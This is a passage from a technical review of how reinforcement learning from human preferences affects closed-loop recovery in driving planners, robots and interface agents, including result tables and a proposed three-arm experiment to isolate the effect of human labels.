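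The Qwen Team first trained the planner by imitation and then used reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating score, new scenes | 7.78 | 7.91 |
| Path error over 5 seconds, same scenes | 2.65 m | 2.67 m |
| Path error over 5 seconds, second dataset | 1.23 m | 1.27 m |
| Left the road, closed loop | 24% | 12% |
| Progress along the route, closed loop | 54% | 48% |
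| Close encounters, closed loop | 38% | 41% |

The car left the road half as often, while the open-loop errors hardly changed. As with TakeAD, the main benefit appears only in closed loop. But the car also made less progress, and the Qwen Team describes the change as a shift to safer, more conservative driving. A cautious car can stay on the road without needing to recover, so leaving the road less often doesn't show that the car got better at recovering from mistakes.

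The results also don't show that the human ratings caused this change. Only 479 of roughly 30,500 training scenes had ratings, and the other rewards came from rules about collisions, road boundaries and progress, or from distance to the recorded path. Training again without those 479 scenes would show how much the ratings contributed, but the reported results don't include that comparison.

Two other papers have part of what is needed to test this. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fine-tunes a planner on more than 66,000 frames in which people had marked aggressive driving. It measures the planner's distance from recorded paths and its score in a simulation where other traffic doesn't react, so neither measure tests whether the planner can recover from its own errors. *DriveDPO* (2025) trains a planner with DPO and tests it both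 in that kind of simulation and on a fully closed-loop benchmark. Running both kinds of test before and after training on human choices would be a good start.

### Robots and interface agents

For robots, the gap can appear in the reward model as well as in the agent. The *Event2Reward* results showed that a reward model can rank recordings well and still train robots poorly.

Live robot tests also need a separate measure of recovery, because a robot that picks up a dropped cup and then runs out of time counts only as a failure in the success rate. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) checks whether the robot later achieves what each failed action was meant to do, and counts this as a recovery even if the whole attempt fails. One benchmark supplies 9,923 of the 12,163 failed actions, so it dominates any overall average. General-purpose AI agents control the robots, and the analysis doesn't examine preference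 training.

Among studies of interface agents, the AndroidFlux training experiment comes closest to testing this. It showed that offline rewards can hide differences in recovery, but its preference labels didn't come from people. In CUA-Recovery, training on repairs also improved performance from clean starts, which is a reason to test agents both from clean starts and from starts after a mistake.

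### Isolating the effect of human preferences

None of these studies isolates the effect of human preferences on the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. An experiment could do so by training three copies of one agent on the same pairs of runs, including many pairs like R and F and many like C and R. The first copy would learn from people's choices. The second would learn from labels set by an automatic check of the outcome, or by a coin toss when both runs succeed or both fail. The third would learn from random labels, to show how much training changes the agent when the labels carry no information.

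Each copy would then attempt the same new tasks twice, once seeing the results of its actions and once with those results hidden, with the same number of turns. Let S be the success rate. The extra benefit of human labels when the agent has feedback is

[S(human, shown) − S(random, shown)] − [S(human, hidden) − S(random, hidden)].

Replacing "random" with "outcome" in the formula gives how much people add beyond an automatic check. With 2,000 attempts in each of the four conditions and success rates near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a difference of about 5 points. Each copy would also need several training runs, because the AndroidFlux results changed noticeably with the random seed.

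The tasks would have to be solvable without feedback at least some of the time. Otherwise every copy would score close to zero with results hidden, and training would appear to help only with feedback. Some tasks should also start in error states, and some should contain actions the agent can't undo. If human labels raise success on the repairable tasks but lower it on the irreversible ones, the agent has learned to rely on being able to correct its mistakes. Scoring single actions on recorded states alongside the live tests would show whether its first choices had also become worse.
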